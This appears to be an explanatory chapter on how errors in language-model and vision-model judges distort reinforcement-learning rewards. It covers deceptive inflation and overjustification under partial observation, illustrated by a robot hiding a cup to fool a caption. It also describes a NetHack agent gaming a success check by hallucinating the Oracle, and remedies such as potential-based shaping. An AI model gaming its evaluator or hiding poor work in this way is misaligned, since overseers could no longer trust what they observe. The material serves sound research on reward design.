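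Captions that miss real successes tend to become less common as the agent trains. If the captions missed every success with the left gripper, the robot would learn to use the right one, and caption accuracy would rise. These false negatives do serious harm mainly when they affect the only practical way to succeed.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They started with a program that rewarded an agent for reaching the right places. One version left out a percentage of those rewards. Another kept them all but added false positives, which were small one-time rewards at wrong places covering a percentage of the map. The false positives hurt the agents more than the missing rewards did. The comparison is not quite even, because 10% of a map can contain far more places than 10% of the goals.

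They also tested trained models that reward an agent based on how closely what it sees or does matches an instruction. Like ELLM, this method is prone to false positives. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old platform game, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. In a grid world where the agent has to visit objects in order, adding these intermediate rewards lowered the score from 24.9 to 12.4 with one version of the model and 19.4 with another.

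### Random and systematic errors

A reward model partly averages out random errors, which affect a state only some of the time. If 10% of the labels for a pair of states are wrong, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 40% are wrong, the gap shrinks to ln 1.5, or about 0.4, but the better state still scores higher. More labels make the estimate of this gap more reliable, but they can't correct a systematic error, which affects a state every time.

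Random errors can still do harm if the software captions every step and gives the reward immediately. Suppose a captioner wrongly reports success on 5% of the steps the robot spends in front of the socket. If these errors are independent, a robot that waits there for 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of at least one false success. With a trained reward model, waiting doesn't help, because the model gives the same observation the same score every time. But any mistake the model has learned from too few labels is then systematic, and the agent can exploit it repeatedly.

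The harm an error does depends on whether the agent can influence it. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the vision-language model Ovis2 chose the second of two images in 81% to 94% of its labels, depending on the task. Because the software put the images in random order, this bias favoured no state, though it did waste labels and pull the states' scores closer together. A bias towards longer captions, which Motif's judge had, is more dangerous because an agent can seek out events that produce long messages.

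### Hiding bad work and showing off good work

Missing information can mislead training even if the judge reasons well. In the model of Lang and colleagues, an evaluator who sees only part of an attempt gives it an apparent value, the average over everything that may have happened. This value can be wrong in two ways:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

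They average these errors over a policy's attempts and compare the policy with a reference, here the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its average overestimation and its apparent value are higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if both its average underestimation and its true value are lower than the reference's, which means the agent gives up some real value to make its work look as good as it is. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

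With unlimited comparisons, standard preference learning favours the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues proved that if this policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

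The learned policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. This is true of most templates and built-in messages, but a vision-language model may word its captions of the same events differently each time.

The theory applies to a language model judge if its captions take the place of the evaluator's observations. Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a cup in a cupboard, which is worth 10 points. The caption mentions only what is visible at the end. The robot can put the cup away, hide it behind the toaster, or hold it up to the camera before putting it away. The training software subtracts 1 point for going to the cupboard and another 2 for showing the cup. Putting the cup away and hiding it both produce the caption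 "The counter is clear."

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value, trusting judge | Apparent value, suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup away | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Hide the cup | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Show the cup, then put it away | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the judge treats a clear counter as proof that the cup is in the cupboard, the agent learns to hide the cup, which is deceptive inflation. If the judge assigns only a 50% probability to the cup being in the cupboard, the agent learns to show the cup before putting it away, which is overjustification. The agent switches between these behaviors when that probability is 70%. At no probability does the agent learn to simply put the cup away, because hiding it produces the same caption with less effort. Captions that report where the cup is would fix this by distinguishing the two outcomes.

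Lang and colleagues trained agents on their two software-installation examples. The agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in one example, and in all but four of the tested settings in the other. A learning method that accounts for how the evaluator interprets missing information found the best policy in three of four tests, while the standard method found it in none.

Lang and Forré (2025) developed this idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding it. If the learning method accounts for this mistake, it can treat their approval as evidence that grasping, rather than hovering, is good.

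A language model judge makes part of this easier, because the designer can prompt it for its estimate of what happened. But the software still needs another way to detect when the hand is really holding the ball, or it can't give the reward at the right time. The judge's beliefs about each relevant feature must also vary enough for its labels to show that feature's value. If captions never mention a key, and the judge's guess about the key never changes, the labels provide no information about the key's value.

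Lang and Forré show that the model of these beliefs doesn't have to match the evaluator's concepts, as long as it can represent them. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model. Their work is theoretical, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues found an agent that exploited the difference between how a situation looked and what it was. NetHack's oracle task gives a reward of 50 for standing near the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down. Motif's agent, trained on both this reward and the judge's, sometimes completed the task but almost never left the first level.

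Instead, it survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, a monster with a hallucinogenic body, which it killed and ate. While the character hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then found another monster and stayed beside it without attacking. Pressing Enter changes the monster's apparent form without using up a turn, so the agent could wait safely until the monster looked like the Oracle. The environment then declared the task complete.

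The error was in the environment's success check, which tested whether the symbol for the Oracle appeared next to the agent, not whether the Oracle was there. The judge made no mistake about the Oracle, because it had labelled pairs of messages before training began, its prompt never mentioned the Oracle, and it had no part in deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

The judge's reward still helped cause the exploit. An agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered it, probably because it lacked the skill to survive long enough and kill the right monster. The agent learned those skills from the judge's reward, and the task reward then reinforced using them for the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but their sum did not.

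A small change to the judge's prompt changed what the agent learned. The new prompt used "messages" instead of "descriptions", and the judge had to comment on its uncertainty and choose the message more likely to show improvement. The general advice about playing well stayed the same. The agent trained with this prompt learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. A designer therefore can't rule out an exploit by reading the prompt, and has to watch what the trained agent does.

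The researchers also corrected the task so that it counted as complete only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still succeeded with both rewards together, though less often than before. With the judge's reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. The agent could therefore reach the real Oracle, but the original success rate had overstated how often it did.

A caption based on the screen would have contained the same error as the success check, that the Oracle was nearby. A template that used the monster's true identity from the game's internal state would have avoided this error. The status line also displays "Hallu" while the character is hallucinating, so adding that line to the caption would at least have given a judge a reason for doubt.

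### Accurate captions, wrong reward

An agent can also go wrong when every caption is accurate. For example, if the caption "The door opens." earns a reward every time, the agent can keep opening and closing the same door.

This problem limited the 2024 experiment in which Klissarov and colleagues replaced Motif's discount for repeated events with an instruction to avoid repetition. Performance collapsed if the judge labelled only data collected before training, or if the reward depended only on the current observation, which doesn't show whether an event has happened before.

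They suggest that old labels failed because the policy changes so often during training. In their mathematical analysis, which supports this, the gap between the agent and the best policy depends partly on how much the learned reward overrates the states the agent currently reaches. A low error on the original data does not limit this overrating.

New labels can correct a reward model that is wrong about unfamiliar states, but they can't supply facts missing from the captions. If the judge labelled the plug robot's latest attempts, it would again read that the plug was in the socket. The designer would have to correct the captions first.

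### What can ties, thresholds and discounts repair?

Letting the judge answer "neither" helps when it can tell from the captions that it lacks the information to choose, but it can't tell this from a confidently wrong caption. Judges also don't always abstain when they should. When Müller and Kudenko tested Ovis2 on images of a robot opening a drawer, its labels were no better than chance, but it answered "no preference" for only 98 of 10,000 pairs.

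Motif's threshold and repeat discount offer further protection. A message m whose score r(m) reaches the threshold, which is the median score, earns

reward = r(m) / N(m)^β

where N(m) counts the message's appearances in the episode and β is normally 3.

The discount limits how much reward the agent can get by repeating an event. Even if a message appears endlessly, the total reward is only about 1.2 times the reward for its first appearance, whereas without the discount, 100 appearances would give 100 times the reward of one. In tests on the score task, Motif worked well with a wide range of thresholds and exponents, but it failed when β was 0, which removes the discount.

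However, the discount does not correct the first reward. The plug robot needs only one false success per attempt, so it would learn the same bad behaviour. The discount also works only if repeated events get the same caption. If a vision-language model describes one event in 50 different ways, simple counting treats it as 50 new events.

The threshold removes noise among low scores but doesn't remove false positives, which score too high. It also discards useful differences among low scores. Some of the lowest-scoring messages in Motif are about kicking the character's pet, and the threshold gives them the same zero reward as a harmless message just below the median. The agent therefore misses a chance to earn more reward but receives no penalty for kicking the pet.

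A stricter threshold can reduce false positives, but only those the judge makes with lower confidence. *VLAW* (2026) trains robots with a vision-language model as the judge of success. The model's direct yes-or-no answers reported success too often, so *VLAW* counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

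Huang and colleagues combined a strict threshold with a reward that the agent can earn only once for each instruction. They also reduced the reward for any instruction that the model marked as completed unusually often. In the grid world, the threshold and one-time reward raised one model's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the reduction raised it further to 37.5. But an agent rewarded only for exploring scored 55.5, and combining exploration with all three changes gave 57.7. The changes therefore removed most of the harm in the grid world but improved little on exploration alone. They helped more in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination scored 0.267 and exploration alone scored 0.174.

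### Potential-based shaping

The remedies above make errors smaller or rarer. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, lets the errors remain but prevents them from changing which policies are best. It uses the score of a state as a potential, Φ, and rewards changes in the potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The software adds F to the task reward.

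Over a whole episode, almost everything cancels. The potential of each state appears once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the first and last potentials remain. If the software sets the potential of every final state to zero, the discounted total is always

−Φ(first state)

The agent can't change its first state, so shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

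Suppose the plug robot starts with a potential of 0.1, and a wrong caption gives the position in front of the socket a potential of 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the robot receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.1, or about 0.79, for moving there and −0.009 for each further step it stays. When the episode ends, the potential falls to zero and the robot receives −0.9. The discounted total is −0.1, the same as if the robot had never gone there. The false caption therefore gives no lasting advantage to that position, though it may still attract the robot early in training.

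Setting the final potential to zero is essential. Lin and colleagues, whose judge compared states in text grid worlds, also rewarded changes in the score but did not do this. Their rewards add up to the last score minus the first, so an agent can earn extra reward by ending an episode in a state the judge overrates. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that the method can lead to suboptimal policies.

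In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping with labels from small vision-language models. In their system, VLM-PBRS, a judge compares images of a robot, and the resulting reward model serves as the potential. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so they keep the potential below 0.9 to make sure the goal is still worth reaching after the potential drops to zero. The judge was the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 for the first four tasks below and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for the three kitchen tasks. A judge that always chose the same image position would be right 49.5% of the time.

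| Task | Correct labels | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better |
| Kitchen: microwave | 75.3% | faster |
| Kitchen: top burner | 70.2% | faster |
| Kitchen: light switch | 60.4% | faster |

On the button task, the agent even learned faster than with a hand-written reward that used exact positions. Label accuracy alone did not determine learning speed. The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but the agent learned them more slowly and less reliably because the robot had more joints to control and more to explore.

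The researchers also added the task reward to RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues' method, which uses the learned score directly as a reward. It helped about as much as shaping did on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. This comparison supports the theory, although RL-VLM-F also used a different prompting procedure.

In a separate test on the door task, a program that knew the right labels flipped a fixed share of them. Agents learned faster when the labels were more accurate, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. When most labels were wrong, agents started out worse than with the task reward alone, but they still learned the task, even with every label wrong. Because the flips were random, except when every label was wrong, the test is weaker evidence about errors that affect only certain states. The guarantee covers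 those errors too, but it only concerns which policy is best, so a misleading potential can still keep an agent exploring the wrong places for so long that it never finds the goal.

The method works with captions as well as images, but it suits state captions better than transition captions. If the potential comes from NetHack's message line, it rises when "The door opens." appears and falls when the next message is blank, so the agent loses nearly all of the reward one step after gaining it. A state caption such as "The door is open" keeps the potential high while the door stays open.

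Potential-based shaping also needs a correct task reward. If the task gives no reward, every policy has the same total reward, so the potential can't supply the missing goal. If the task reward is wrong, shaping preserves the error. In the original oracle task, shaping would have left the hallucination strategy as attractive as the environment's success check made it.
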